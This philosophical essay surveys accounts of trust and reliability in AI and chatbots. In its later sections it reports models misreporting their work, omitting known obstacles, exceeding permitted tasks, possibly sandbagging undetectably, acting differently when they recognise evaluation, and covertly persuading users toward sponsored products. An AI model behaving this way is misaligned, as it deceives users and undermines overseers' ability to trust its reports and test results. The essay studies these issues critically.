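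People have asked chatbots an enormous number of questions, but this does not amount to a track record, because most users never report whether the answers were right. A biopsy eventually shows whether a classifier was correct about a mole, but there is no comparable check when someone accepts a chatbot's account of a medieval war and moves on.

Experts can judge answers in their own subjects, and developers hire some to write and rate answers. But a chatbot covers almost every subject, so no single group of experts could say when its output is implausible, and usually no expert is present when a user reads it. The chatbot therefore most clearly lacks validation for its whole range of uses and a history that includes outcomes. Robustness tests and experts provide some support, but this varies by topic.

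Computational reliabilists can narrow their claim to a single task. A hospital that uses a chatbot only to summarise discharge letters can check a sample of summaries against the letters and build a record for that task. They can also count the user as part of the reliable process. Ferrario and colleagues imagine Jack, a mathematics student whose chatbot sometimes invents steps. He asks it for alternative calculations, tries unusual cases and checks against his textbook, so he often catches its mistakes, and it sometimes exposes his. His friend Lloyd then has some reason to accept what Jack and the chatbot produce together. This reply works, but it justifies trust only in the chatbot as Jack uses it, so Lloyd would gain little by using the same chatbot himself.

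### Why a high score may not be enough

Durán now defines reliability as a propensity, or standing tendency, to produce correct results, and not merely as a track record. The record is evidence of this tendency, but a classifier that got its first 50 moles right by luck is not reliable, and a newly finished one may be reliable before it has any record.

Durán also wants more than evidence of accuracy. In 2016 the computer scientists Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a system on about 1,850 identity photographs to separate criminals from non-criminals by their faces. It scored 0.954 on a standard measure of the probability that a system ranks a randomly chosen criminal's photograph above a randomly chosen non-criminal's, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Durán takes this, not quite correctly, to mean that the system classified about 95 per cent of the faces correctly. When Wu and Zhang retrained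 the system with the labels shuffled at random, its accuracy fell to 48 per cent, so the original system had evidently found some real difference between the two sets of photographs.

Durán argues that this does not justify believing that a particular person is a criminal, however accurate the system is, because it has no connection with what researchers know about crime. He therefore sorts evidence of reliability into three types: technical performance, including accuracy and error handling; how well the system incorporates the relevant science; and whether its results survive testing and debate among experts.

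This is hard to reconcile with reliabilism. If the system correctly identified criminals in 95 per cent of new cases, its verdicts would come from a process that usually produces true beliefs, and beliefs based on them would be justified under Goldman's theory. If its success depended on how Wu and Zhang had selected the photographs, better validation would reveal this. Durán's extra requirements are easier to defend as guidance on what to validate. Someone who knows how courts and police produce the label "criminal" will know which biases to look for in the photographs.

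Another of his examples makes a better case for looking beyond accuracy. Rich Caruana and colleagues studied a system that predicted how dangerous pneumonia would be for different patients, and it rated patients with asthma as low risk. The rating was statistically correct, but it reflected the different care that such patients receive, while doctors reading it would assume the same care for everyone. A doctor who sent asthmatic patients home because of their low scores could put them in danger, since the scores predicted their risk when they received that care.

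High average accuracy can also hide a disastrous mistake. Durán and Pozzi (2025), in *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI*, imagine a medical system that usually agrees with oncologists but classifies one cancer patient as healthy. The system is still reliable under computational reliabilism, and Durán and Pozzi leave open whether doctors may keep relying on it. Even a very reliable system can make an error, so this one does not by itself show that doctors should stop. They would have more reason to stop if the patient belonged to a group that the validation had missed, because the same error could then recur.

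Durán and Pozzi present computational reliabilism as an account of reliance, although the 2018 paper had "trust" in its title. They treat the dispute over whether AI could meet the further requirements of trust as a separate matter. The reliabilist argument therefore does not support thick trust, and someone who rejects all talk of trusting machines can still accept the argument.

### Trust in AI as a source of information

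Alvarado (2022), in *What kind of trust does AI deserve, if any?*, uses the word "trust" only for what he calls epistemic trust. He defines it, following the philosopher Torsten Wilholt, as trust placed in someone or something strictly as a provider of information or conveyor of knowledge.

Alvarado bases his argument on what AI is for, since people classify most artefacts by their function. A bulldozer extends people's physical abilities, while a telescope helps them find things out by extending their perception. In Alvarado's view, AI is an epistemic technology, meaning that people design and use it above all to expand their capacities as knowers. If they trust it, they should therefore trust it in that role. He accordingly rejects three models for trust in AI: trust in medicines, trust between people, and patients' trust in doctors as providers of care.

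He claims that AI cannot deserve any kind of trust other than epistemic trust, and he leaves open whether it deserves that. He also distinguishes his position from that of Ryan, who rules out trust in AI because it is an artefact.

The argument from function suits a diagnostic classifier better than it suits chatbots. Some companies sell chatbots as companions, and others sell systems that book travel or write software. Someone who counts on a companion chatbot for comfort has not misunderstood what the product is for. If she is making a mistake, it must be for another reason, perhaps Hatherley's point that nothing matters to the machine.

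Epistemic trust may also be thicker than it sounds. Koskinen, following Wilholt, points out that trust among scientists includes accepting how a colleague weighs the risks of error. The mole classifier depends on a similar judgement. If its designers lower the threshold for labelling a mole malignant, it will miss fewer cancers, but more healthy people will have biopsies. A doctor who accepts its results also accepts this choice, and a record of accuracy can't show whether it was a good one. Ferrario and colleagues partly address this by counting an acceptable balance of errors as evidence of reliability, but people still have to decide what is acceptable.

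### Records from other fields

Durán and Formanek themselves mention that a method with a good history in one domain can become unreliable in a completely different one. Durán's example is Watson for Oncology, an IBM system that recommends cancer treatments. He describes it as successful in the United States, but in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its outputs matched the local doctors' judgement. The contrast is less clear than it appears, because journalists reported that IBM had exaggerated the system's abilities, and doctors in different countries may simply practise differently.

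A system's record can be misleading in a new setting even if its error rates stay the same. Suppose the mole classifier correctly labels 90 per cent of malignant moles and 90 per cent of benign ones. A specialist clinic examines 1,000 moles, of which 100 are malignant. The classifier flags 90 of these and 90 of the 900 benign ones, so half of its warnings are correct. A phone app then uses the same classifier on 1,000 moles from the general public, of which only 10 are malignant. It flags 9 of these and 99 benign ones, so about 8 per cent of its warnings are correct. The classifier still labels 90 per cent of all moles correctly, but a warning from it is now much weaker evidence of cancer.

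Defenders such as Durán accept that an algorithm may be reliable in one context and not in another, and Ferrario and colleagues define reliability only for a particular task. This answers the objection for the classifier, whose task is easy to state. It helps less with a chatbot, because a single question can fall under several tasks. Asking whether a child can take ibuprofen with a certain antibiotic falls under "answering questions", "answering medical questions" and "answering questions about children's medicines", and the chatbot's accuracy may differ for each. Epistemologists call the difficulty of choosing the right description the generality problem, and reliabilism faced it long before chatbots existed. The narrowest description is the most informative, but it is also the one for which a record is least likely to be available.

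### Records of earlier versions

Goldman's espresso machine supports a prediction about tomorrow's cup only if the same machine is still there tomorrow. Durán and Formanek likewise assume that developers eventually settle on a stable version of a simulation. Companies often replace the model behind a chatbot within months, and they can alter its instructions or search tools without changing the product's name, so users may be on a new version by the time they have learned where the old one goes wrong.

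Ferrario and colleagues agree that updates can quickly erode the basis for relying on a system. They recommend that institutions track versions, tell users about changes and specify in advance which changes require new validation. Similarly, *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations* assesses the support for each recommendation separately, and the same recommendation can receive a different assessment when it comes from a different model.

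A defender can add that part of the record still applies after an update. Durán and Formanek take from the philosopher Eric Winsberg the idea that techniques for building models have their own records of success and failure. A developer whose last five versions were accurate probably has sound methods, which is some reason to expect the sixth to be accurate too. The developer can also run the old tests on the new version much faster than it collected the original record, although the results mean little if the test questions were in the training data. But a version that does better on average can still do worse on a particular user's questions.

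Ordinary users can't easily rebuild the record themselves. If someone checks 300 randomly chosen answers and finds no mistakes, she can be about 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 in 100 of the system's answers are wrong. But if she checks one answer a day and the company replaces the model after three months, she will have checked only about 90. Even if all of them were correct, she could be equally confident only that the error rate was below about 1 in 30. That figure would apply to her questions as a whole, and she would know far less about any one subject.

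### Records that users never see

Most people who use a chatbot have never looked at any evidence of its accuracy. For a strict process reliabilist this does not matter, because a reliable process can justify a person's belief even if the person does not know that it is reliable. Children, for example, learn from accurate books long before they can judge whether a publisher is reliable.

*The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* (2025) accepts that knowledge requires reliability but holds that people must also have access to the grounds of their beliefs. Suppose two people use chatbots that look identical, but only one of the chatbots is accurate, and both people accept a fluent answer without further thought. Process reliabilism implies that only the person with the accurate chatbot is justified, even though both did the same thing. The theory may be right about justification,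 but it doesn't help either person decide what to believe.

Thin trust also includes the belief that the source is worth relying on, and this belief needs support. A user who has never seen the source's record may base the belief on the company's reputation or on how confident the answers sound. Her trust can then be well placed by luck. Nickel adds the condition that she believes she is entitled to rely on the source, and that belief needs support too.

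Durán and Formanek's second step addresses part of this problem by requiring anyone who claims that a process is reliable to give reasons. Somebody must hold the evidence, but it need not be the user. Passengers can reasonably step into a lift without reading its inspection certificate, provided inspectors do their job. For AI, Ferrario and colleagues propose a reporting checklist covering a system's intended use, its performance and how its operators handle updates, so that patients and regulators could assess a system they cannot examine directly.

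Koskinen thinks the comparison with ordinary instruments fails. On the usual view, a scientist may rely on an instrument she does not understand if someone trustworthy understands it and takes responsibility for it. A lift inspector, for example, understands lifts. But nobody can fully follow how an essentially opaque AI system reaches its results, so Koskinen calls reliance on it blind.

Durán and Pozzi doubt that looking inside an AI system would solve the problem. Researchers usually explain an opaque system with another program, which may itself be biased or mistaken, so they would need a third program to check the second. Testing the system from outside avoids this regress. Doctors similarly prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, because they could see what it did. Alvarado would reject medicines as a model for trust in AI, but the comparison only has to show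 that testing can sometimes substitute for understanding.

Outside tests help only if there are enough of them. Durán and Pozzi warn of a "tyranny of the few", in which the few available indicators dominate the assessment of a system. They do not know how many would be enough. Chatbots are especially exposed to this problem because much of the published evidence about a new model consists of scores its developer chose to report.

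## The view that AI can earn thicker trust by how it behaves

Some philosophers and AI researchers think an AI system could meet standards like honesty as well as accuracy, and would then deserve more than thin trust. A chatbot can score well on accuracy tests and still present guesses as facts, or claim to have checked a source it never opened. Someone who expects honesty from an informant would object to both, even if the answers turned out to be right. People who hold this view agree with Ryan and Hatherley that trust takes more than a good record, but they don't think trusting AI is a category mistake, because in their view a trustworthy system needs no motives.

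### Competence, falsifiability and virtue

Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) give a detailed set of such standards in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, for AI systems that gather and produce knowledge with little supervision. One example is a system that reads the research on a question and writes a report. They argue that such a system needs demonstrable competence, falsifiability and epistemically virtuous behaviour to deserve trust as a source.

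Competence includes knowing how well established a claim is. An examiner could give a system statements about a disputed diet and ask it to sort them into established facts, inferences, opinions and speculation. Marchal and colleagues say that current models often confuse these categories. They also want tests of how well a system keeps up with events. A system that learns Leo XIV is the new pope, for example, should also update its answers about the Catholic Church's views on certain issues. Most existing tests cannot measure this, because they ask narrow questions about a fixed body of text.

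Falsifiability here means that a system presents its conclusions so that other people can show them to be wrong. On request, it should supply an audit trail, which Marchal and colleagues compare to the methods section of a scientific paper. The trail would record the evidence and tools the system used, how it weighed conflicting evidence, and what would overturn its conclusion. If a system concluded that two medicines were safe to take together, a pharmacist could look up the trials it cited and judge whether it had good reason to discount one with a contrary result.

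An audit trail is useful only if it describes how the system actually reached its answer. Researchers can test this by giving a model an irrelevant cue and checking whether its explanation mentions the cue. In a 2023 study cited by Marchal and colleagues, Miles Turpin and colleagues showed models sample questions whose correct option was always A. The models became more likely to choose A on new questions, but their explanations almost never mentioned the pattern. Marchal and colleagues conclude that a model's written reasoning can be a plausible justification for an answer that was already determined, so current models do not yet meet this standard.

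On this view, the relevant virtues are truthfulness, humility about the limits of one's knowledge, and readiness to revise one's views. A simple test of humility is to ask questions that nobody can answer and count how often the system says it does not know. Examiners can also measure calibration, the match between a system's stated confidence and how often it is right. Marchal and colleagues call the honesty of current models "somewhat limited and brittle" and say models tend to be overconfident. However, the three studies they cite for overconfidence date from 2020 to 2023, so those studies tested much weaker models than people use now.

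In their view, systems that reliably behave in these ways do the same job as honest people, "regardless of their internal states". For example, a chatbot that reliably warns people about dangerous combinations of medicines does not also have to care about those people.

Pritchard would still object that the chatbot believes nothing it presents. His creationist teacher would do well under this framework, because her lessons are accurate and she can show her pupils the evidence. She would fail only if she lied when asked what she believed. Anyone who thinks her pupils could rightly feel betrayed even if nobody had asked will find the framework too weak.

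The framework doesn't require an AI system to have motives or feelings, but it still depends partly on what goes on inside the system. Checking whether an audit trail is faithful means comparing it with how the system computed its answer. Marchal and colleagues hope that researchers who study the inner workings of models will one day be able to do this, but they admit that the methods may not work on the largest models.

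All eight authors work for Google DeepMind or Google Research, and Google develops such systems. A standard based on behaviour suits developers, who can train a system to behave well but have no known way to give it goodwill. But the paper also reports that current models fall short on all three properties, and it argues that the public should help decide how much error is unacceptable in fields such as medicine and law.

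### Obligations without motives

Simion and Kelp (2023), in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence*, offer a general explanation of why certain properties make a system trustworthy, which a list of those properties does not provide. They hold that being trustworthy means having a strong disposition to fulfil one's obligations. A trustworthy babysitter, for example, reliably does what a babysitter ought to do, whatever his reasons. They quote the philosopher Simon Blackburn, who observed that people often trust "without knowing much about the psychology of the one-trusted".

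Software has made no promises, so Simion and Kelp derive its obligations from its functions. A heart ought to pump blood because past hearts did so, which helps explain why hearts still exist. Artefacts can acquire functions in the same way, and also from their designers' intentions. Simion and Kelp imagine a cancer-detection system that by design cannot recognise even the simplest tumours. It works as its designers intended, but it still fails an obligation, since systems of its kind exist because they find tumours.

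A system's obligations to its users then depend on what it is for. Simion and Kelp think a credit-scoring system probably has to explain its decisions, because rejected applicants need to know how to improve their scores. A diagnostic system does not have to explain complicated medicine to patients who could not follow it.

Kelp and Simion (2024), in *Trustworthy AI*, use an example from Katherine Hawley to distinguish thicker trust from reliability. A man brings extra sandwiches to work every day. His colleagues can predict that he will bring them tomorrow, but he does not owe them sandwiches, so they have no right to feel betrayed if he stops. Users of an AI system can predict that it will work, but they can also hold that it ought to, because it has a function. For this reason, Kelp and Simion do not find it absurd to say that an AI system could betray someone.

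This stretches the idea of betrayal a long way. A lift has a function too, but hardly anyone would say it had betrayed them by stopping above the floor. The account explains how a machine can be at fault, which we cannot explain if trust is mere prediction, but the fault is not moral. The trust it supports is much thinner than Baier's and close to Nickel's, in which a person believes she is entitled to rely on something.

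Kelp and Simion also argue that philosophers need an account on which current AI can be trustworthy. They point out that some systems already diagnose certain cancers better than doctors, and that people who don't trust those systems may refuse to use them. This is a good reason to want patients to accept accurate diagnoses, but it does not show that the systems are trustworthy. Evidence of the systems' accuracy might persuade patients just as well.

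Another difficulty is that a system's function may be bad. Carter (2023), in *Simion and Kelp on trustworthy AI*, doubts that the account works much beyond cases like cancer diagnosis. One of his examples is YouTube's recommendation system, whose function is to keep people watching. It could do this perfectly while spreading conspiracy theories, and on this account it would then seem fully trustworthy. Kelp and Simion reply that it would be trustworthy only at keeping people watching. They compare it to a gang member who promptly kills when his boss orders it, and who is trustworthy as a gang member even though what he does is abhorrent.

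The reply is consistent, but it makes the account less useful for judging chatbots. Suppose chatbots sell well partly because they flatter their users. Flattery would then help explain why they continue to exist, so it might count as one of their functions, and a chatbot could fulfil it perfectly while misleading people. Simion and Kelp do say that the practice of telling people things has the function of giving them knowledge. If that function applies to chatbots, a chatbot that misleads people with flattery fails as an informant, even if it sells well. But users would have to see it as an informant to judge it this way, and the company selling it may have a different idea of what it is for.

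### A separate kind of trust for machines

In *Keep trusting! A plea for the notion of Trustworthy AI*, Zanotti, Petrolo and colleagues (2023) start from what people want to use the phrase "trustworthy AI" for. They think comparing definitions of trust cannot settle the dispute, because philosophers disagree about which relationships count as trust. Zanotti and colleagues look instead at the European guidelines that Ryan criticised. Accuracy falls under only one of the guidelines' seven requirements, and the others include privacy, fairness, transparency, human oversight and accountability.

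Zanotti and colleagues propose that trust in AI and trust in people are separate notions with a common core. Both require reliability plus something that gives people some assurance when they are vulnerable. Someone who climbs a rickety ladder while a colleague holds it relies on the colleague's strength and attention, and also on the colleague's moral obligation not to let go on purpose. With an AI system, fairness, transparency and oversight are supposed to provide a similar assurance. They reserve this notion of trust for AI, rather than defining one for every gadget, because AI systems work more independently than lifts or thermostats, often in ways that people cannot follow.

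One of their examples is software that detects skin cancer. In tests, such classifiers have matched or outperformed doctors, but some do significantly worse on dark skin. A reliabilist can accept this, because it only means that the classifier is less reliable for those patients. Responsibility is a better example. If a diagnosis is wrong, the patient will want to know who is responsible, and an accuracy score doesn't settle that.

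Someone could accept all these standards and still call the result "reliance", keeping "trust" for people. Zanotti and colleagues answer that reliance hardly captures the risk and vulnerability involved in using AI. This is unconvincing, since a skydiver relying on a parachute is also vulnerable. They argue more convincingly that European institutions already use "trustworthy" for this set of standards, and that a separate notion of trust for AI lets them keep doing so without implying that machines have goodwill. But some of the standards, such as oversight and accountability, describe the people around a system more than its behaviour.

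### Good behaviour in tests and in use

Whichever account is right, users need to know how a system will behave when they use it, and most of the evidence comes from tests. Kelp and Simion say that an artefact ought to fulfil its function under normal conditions. For a chatbot, normal conditions are people's ordinary conversations with it, and a test is useful only as evidence of how the chatbot behaves in those conversations.

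A system may behave worse in use than in tests because people ask questions that the tests left out, or insist on a wrong answer for half an hour. Language models can also sometimes recognise that they are being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. A model that behaved better when it recognised a test would look more honest than it was. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, "showed more signs of evaluation awareness" than GPT-6 Astra, released that September. This makes good test results weaker evidence of how the newer model behaves in use, though it does not prove that the model behaves worse outside tests.

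OpenAI has admitted a related weakness in its tests. Transformer, a publication about AI, quotes the company as saying that if GPT-6 Astra secretly underperformed on purpose, "we would likely be unable to catch it".

Developers can narrow the gap by making their tests more like ordinary use. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI ran a simulation with more than 54,000 tasks from its own use of Codex, its programming tool. Sify reports that the model produced about half as many serious warnings of misaligned behaviour (behaviour that goes against what people want from it) as the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI described Astra as better aligned and better at staying within what it was authorised to do. But OpenAI's staff may use Codex differently from the public, and TNW (2026) pointed out that nobody had independently reproduced OpenAI's figures when the model came out. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026)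 does include sections on alignment tests by two outside organisations, the UK's AI Security Institute and Apollo Research.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said that it would not release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October, because the model had not met its safety and alignment standards in internal tests. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor. In some tests it did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its permitted tasks without checking first. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within scope and on how it told users about its work.

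The model had improved in other ways. Jain said it had become less likely to give up on hard tasks, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns*. A new version of a product can evidently become more persistent without becoming more honest, which supports Marchal and colleagues' decision to assess competence and virtue separately.

The misreporting also creates a problem for audit trails. If a model claims to have searched three databases but searched only one, its account will mislead anyone who uses it to check the answer. A log that other software records automatically would be safer. Marchal and colleagues propose standard logs for exchanges between AI systems.

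OpenAI's tests found the problem before release, and the company changed its plans as a result. Developers can therefore test for some kinds of dishonesty and act on the results. But the tests cannot show what they missed, and a good result for one version did not guarantee one for the next. The case is also limited evidence about chatbots in general. The news reports give no figures for how often the model misreported its work, and the problems arose when it was carrying out tasks rather than answering questions about subjects such as history or medicine.

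Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* says that OpenAI planned to keep the same base model, investigate the cause of the deceptive behaviour, and use further training that rewards correct behaviour. Such training might make a model more honest, or only better at passing the checks used in training. Test scores may not show which has happened, especially if the tests resemble the training.

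Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra came out nearly two months later. In passages quoted by thezvi, OpenAI says the new model performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was "more likely to omit known obstacles" when reporting its work. So even the version OpenAI chose to release was in one respect less candid than the model it replaced.

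### How people judge each other's character

Defenders of the behavioural view can reply that nobody directly observes another person's goodwill either. An employer judges an applicant's honesty from references and past conduct, and friends learn from years of experience that they can count on each other. Defenders can therefore argue that behaviour may be good enough evidence about machines too.

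This view is a fair reply to anyone who demands certainty about a system's inner states before trusting it, because people could not meet that demand either. The evidence about a model could in some ways be better than the evidence about a person. Examiners can ask a model the same question ten thousand times, changing a word each time, and examine its internal computations, which no employer can do with a job applicant.

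However, people draw on a lot of background knowledge to judge character. An employer knows roughly what tempts people to lie, so she knows what to ask a referee about. She also knows that it is hard to keep up a pretence for years, and that a dishonest employee risks his job and reputation. Marchal and colleagues themselves say that peer review and penalties for dishonesty support the credibility of human experts. A model has no career to lose, although its developer may lose customers. A model can also make errors that no expert would make, and it may similarly be dishonest in places where nobody would think to look.

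If a friend has been kind for 20 years, goodwill is the most likely reason, but a chatbot sends kind messages because its developers trained it to. Marchal and colleagues can accept this explanation, since they ask only for honest behaviour. Baier's kind of trust depends on goodwill, however, and the chatbot's kindness is not evidence of that.

People are not perfectly consistent either. Someone who is scrupulous about money may lie freely about her age, and her friends learn to trust her about some things and not others. The same approach suits AI. If a model has summarised medical research honestly in many realistic tests that it could not easily recognise as tests, users have good reason to expect honest summaries from that version. They have much less reason to believe its claims about how many papers it read.

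## The view that trust belongs to the people behind the system

When people cross a bridge, they trust the engineers and builders responsible for it, not the bridge. Koskinen uses this example to describe how epistemologists usually think about instruments. By the same reasoning, someone who trusts a chatbot should instead trust the people who designed it, tested it and answer for it. Caltagirone and colleagues quote Thomas Metzinger: "Machines are not trustworthy; only humans can be trustworthy (or untrustworthy)." Trust in these people can be thick, because engineers and managers can have the goodwill and obligations that Ryan and Hatherley argue machines lack.

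### What users may expect from makers

In *Epistemically engineered environments*, the philosopher Sanford Goldberg (2017) thinks that taking information from an instrument differs from believing a speaker but is still a kind of dependence that epistemologists should recognise. People design and make instruments within social practices that entitle users to expect certain things. A cook who reads a thermometer, for example, can expect the manufacturer to have marked the scale correctly.

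One of Goldberg's examples is a stopped clock that happens to show the right time when a woman looks at it. Whether her belief about the time is justified depends partly on whether she was entitled to expect someone to keep the clock running. At a railway station she probably was, so the staff's failure can undermine her justification even though she could not have known about it. If nobody was responsible for the clock, she may be justified and merely lucky to be right. This seems backwards, since a station clock seems the better source. A possible explanation is that part of her reason for believing the station clock was that the staff maintain it, and on this occasion they hadn't.

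Chatbot users have less basis for trust than users of more familiar instruments. Goldberg argues that familiarity with the practices around instruments can justify someone in believing that a particular instrument is reliable. Most people know roughly how accurate a clock should be, but there is no settled standard for how often a chatbot may be wrong, and companies lower expectations further by warning that their chatbots can make mistakes. Goldberg also thinks users are entitled to hear about innovations that affect how they use an instrument. A company that replaces the model behind its chatbot without telling users seems to fail to meet this requirement.

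Duenser and Douglas (2023), in *Who to Trust, How and Why*, describe a "duality of trust", in which people rely on a technology and trust its supplier. Someone who distrusts a company because of its values may still use its product, because it has worked well or because they have confidence in the regulations the company follows. Duenser and Douglas call confidence in rules and formal controls procedural trust. They warn that controls can also make people seem less trustworthy, because good conduct may look like a response to the controls, as with a tax adviser who is audited.

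They also distinguish causing harm from being ethically responsible for it. An AI system may cause a bad decision, but its developers are responsible, and treating the system as a moral agent could help them avoid blame. In practice, a user may not know whom to blame. A health app might run on another company's model and draw on web pages that neither company wrote. If its advice is wrong, each company can blame the other or whoever wrote the pages.

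### Friends and services

In *AI and Trust*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier also holds people responsible for what AI does, but he doubts that the companies controlling it deserve much trust. He distinguishes interpersonal trust, which is confidence in a friend's intentions, from social trust, which is confidence that strangers and organisations will behave predictably. Morals and reputation support interpersonal trust, while laws and security technology support social trust. A friend or the Post Office will probably deliver a parcel across town, but only a service like the Post Office can grow into a global delivery system, because nobody can know every courier.

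Social trust in this sense resembles Putnam's thin trust in strangers. It is also thin in the philosophers' sense, because it requires only reliability and predictability.

Schneier worries that people confuse the two. They already think of companies as friends, and companies encourage this with mascots and chatty social media accounts. He expects the confusion to be worse with AI because people will converse with it in ordinary language and tell a personal assistant much more than they tell a search engine. People also tend to assume that things are the same inside as they appear on the surface. This assumption works well enough with other people, but it fails with a chatbot, which talks like a person but is a corporate system.

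A company can profit from this mistake. Schneier calls many internet services "double agents" because they appear to work for the user while secretly working for their owners. A chatbot may recommend a hotel because it suits the traveller best or because the hotel paid the company, and the conversation could look the same in both cases.

Schneier bases this prediction mainly on search engines and social networks, which make money from advertising and personal data. Their history is a good reason for suspicion, but it doesn't show what any particular chatbot does. He also says that reputation as well as law limits how badly companies behave, and a company caught selling its answers could lose many users.

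### What is known about advertising in chatbot answers

OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT on 9 February 2026, for adults in the United States on its free and low-cost plans. By August it had extended them to countries including the United Kingdom, Brazil and Japan. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) states that the ads are labelled, separate from the answers and have no influence on them. Search Engine Journal reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in November 2025 that letting advertisers pay for a higher ranking would be "catastrophic".

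Other companies describe similar arrangements. Qiu and Mei (2026), in *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention*, compared official policies as of May 2026. Microsoft places ads below Copilot's answers. Google shows ads above and below its AI-written search summaries, and in some markets within the summaries. Anthropic has promised to keep its chatbot, Claude, free of ads. These are the companies' own descriptions, and users cannot confirm them just by reading the answers.

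The Czech company Marketing Miner asked ChatGPT 3,600 questions three times each. According to Metro.cz's *Ptáte se ChatGPT, co koupit?*, ads appeared under about three quarters of the answers, and in 89 per cent of consumer conversations the advertiser was not among the brands ChatGPT recommended. This fits OpenAI's claim but does not prove it, because the company did not compare these answers with the ones ChatGPT would have given without advertisers.

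Qiu and Mei define commercial influence as the probability that a chatbot recommends a product when someone has intervened commercially, minus the probability when nobody has. In their notation, this is P(x | do(π), u, c) − P(x | do(∅), u, c), where x is the product, u the user's preferences, c the context and π the intervention.

Researchers at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai gave 12 models the same medical cases with and without a labelled drug advertisement placed before them. ConsumerAffairs' *Drug ads can influence AI treatment recommendations, study finds* reports that the models chose the advertised drug in 47.6 per cent of responses with the ad and 35 per cent without it. Ads for products that lacked supporting evidence generally did not sway their choices. Mahmud Omar, who led the research, said in a news release quoted in HealthDay's *AI Health Advice Can Be Influenced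 By Drug Advertising, Study Warns* (2026) that the answers often appeared reasonable and that the ad's influence could be easy to miss.

In this experiment the models read the ad before answering, which is different from showing the user an ad below a finished answer, so the result is not evidence against OpenAI's claim. But it could matter for a chatbot that searches the web and reads pages that contain ads.

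Companies could influence users much more if they wanted to. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, asked 2,012 regular readers of e-books to choose a book from a large catalogue. The researchers had randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored, so people choosing at random would have picked a sponsored one about 20 per cent of the time.

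| How participants found a book | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in identifying promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine that ranked sponsored books higher | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that listed sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade covertly | 40.7% | 9.5% |

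The labels made no statistically significant difference to what people chose. Most of those who had chosen to keep their book rather than take a one-dollar bonus still kept it after learning which books were sponsored. This may only mean that people don't much mind being steered towards a free novel, and they might react differently if it were a mortgage. Salvi and colleagues instructed the models to persuade, so the experiment shows what chatbots can do but not whether companies currently use them this way.

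Some influence would be difficult to label. Qiu and Mei describe four levels: mentioning a product, framing a subject, redirecting what a user does next, and shaping the user's preferences over time. For example, a chatbot funded by dehumidifier makers could dwell on the dangers of damp without naming a brand. Qiu and Mei find that current systems and proposals concentrate on product mentions, which are the easiest to detect.

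*Just Ask for a Table* (2026) reports that a short prompt from the user removed the effect of sponsorship on recommendations in all 12 models tested, except when the sponsored product was harmful. But users need to suspect a problem before they would use such a prompt, and few people in the book experiment suspected one.

Even an honest company may not fully control its chatbot's recommendations. Marketplace's *How easy is it to game AI search results?* (2026) mentions a researcher who invented a deodorant brand and got ChatGPT to recommend it over real ones. The people behind an answer can therefore include people outside the company.

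There is also financial pressure to change the current arrangement. The Russian newspaper Kommersant, in *ChatGPT не дружит с рекламной выручкой*, reports a study by Christian Schulze and Maximilian Kaiser in which advertisers earned $0.52 per dollar spent on ChatGPT ads, compared with $3.40 on Google search ads. Schulze and Kaiser say that OpenAI could make more money by integrating ads into answers but might lose users' trust. None of this evidence shows that a major company is selling its chatbot's recommendations, but users would probably struggle to notice if one did. For now, they mostly have to trust what the companies tell them.

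### Koskinen's argument about responsibility

Even an honest company can't take full responsibility for a system that nobody understands. Koskinen makes this argument about science, where people who depend on work they can't check trust colleagues who can take responsibility for it.

Instruments fit into the same arrangement as long as someone understands them. The makers of a biologist's electron microscope, for example, can vouch that they followed accepted procedures and made acceptable choices about how to balance different kinds of error. When she relies on the microscope, she is therefore relying on its makers.

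This view is harder to apply to AI because some AI is essentially opaque, meaning that human limits prevent anyone from knowing all the steps that matter to its results. In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, Humphreys (2008) was writing about computer simulations, whose calculations are too fast and complex for any person or group to reproduce or understand in practice. A large research project may also be too much for any one person to understand, but each part can still have someone who understands it.

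Koskinen applies this to AI systems such as image classifiers. When the biologist uses one to sort photographs of cells, the engineers who built it know its design and training data, but they cannot fully trace how it gets from a photograph to a label. So although she depends on the classifier much as she depends on a colleague, nobody can take full, informed responsibility for its results in the way a colleague could. Nor can anyone vouch for every value-laden choice in the system, since some may have arisen during training without anyone deciding on them.

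Some essential opacity may be temporary. Humphreys accepts that new mathematics could replace some simulations with solutions that people can follow. Research on the inner workings of AI models might similarly make parts of them understandable, but Koskinen's problem remains as long as important parts are still opaque.

### Three ways out that she rejects

Computational reliabilism is the view that tests can justify relying on opaque systems. Koskinen agrees that it describes well how scientists actually use AI, but she rejects it as a full solution because it ignores responsibility and because even thorough tests leave the process opaque. One of her examples is a printed patch of psychedelic colours that Tom Brown and colleagues designed to fool image classifiers. When the patch was in a photograph, the classifiers labelled the scene a toaster, whatever else was in it.

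This reply is less decisive than it looks. Koskinen thinks scientists need thick trust partly because colleagues can invent data or steal ideas. An image classifier has no motive to do either, so replacing a colleague with one removes some of the need for thick trust. The choices about acceptable errors remain, as does the risk of mistakes like the toaster.

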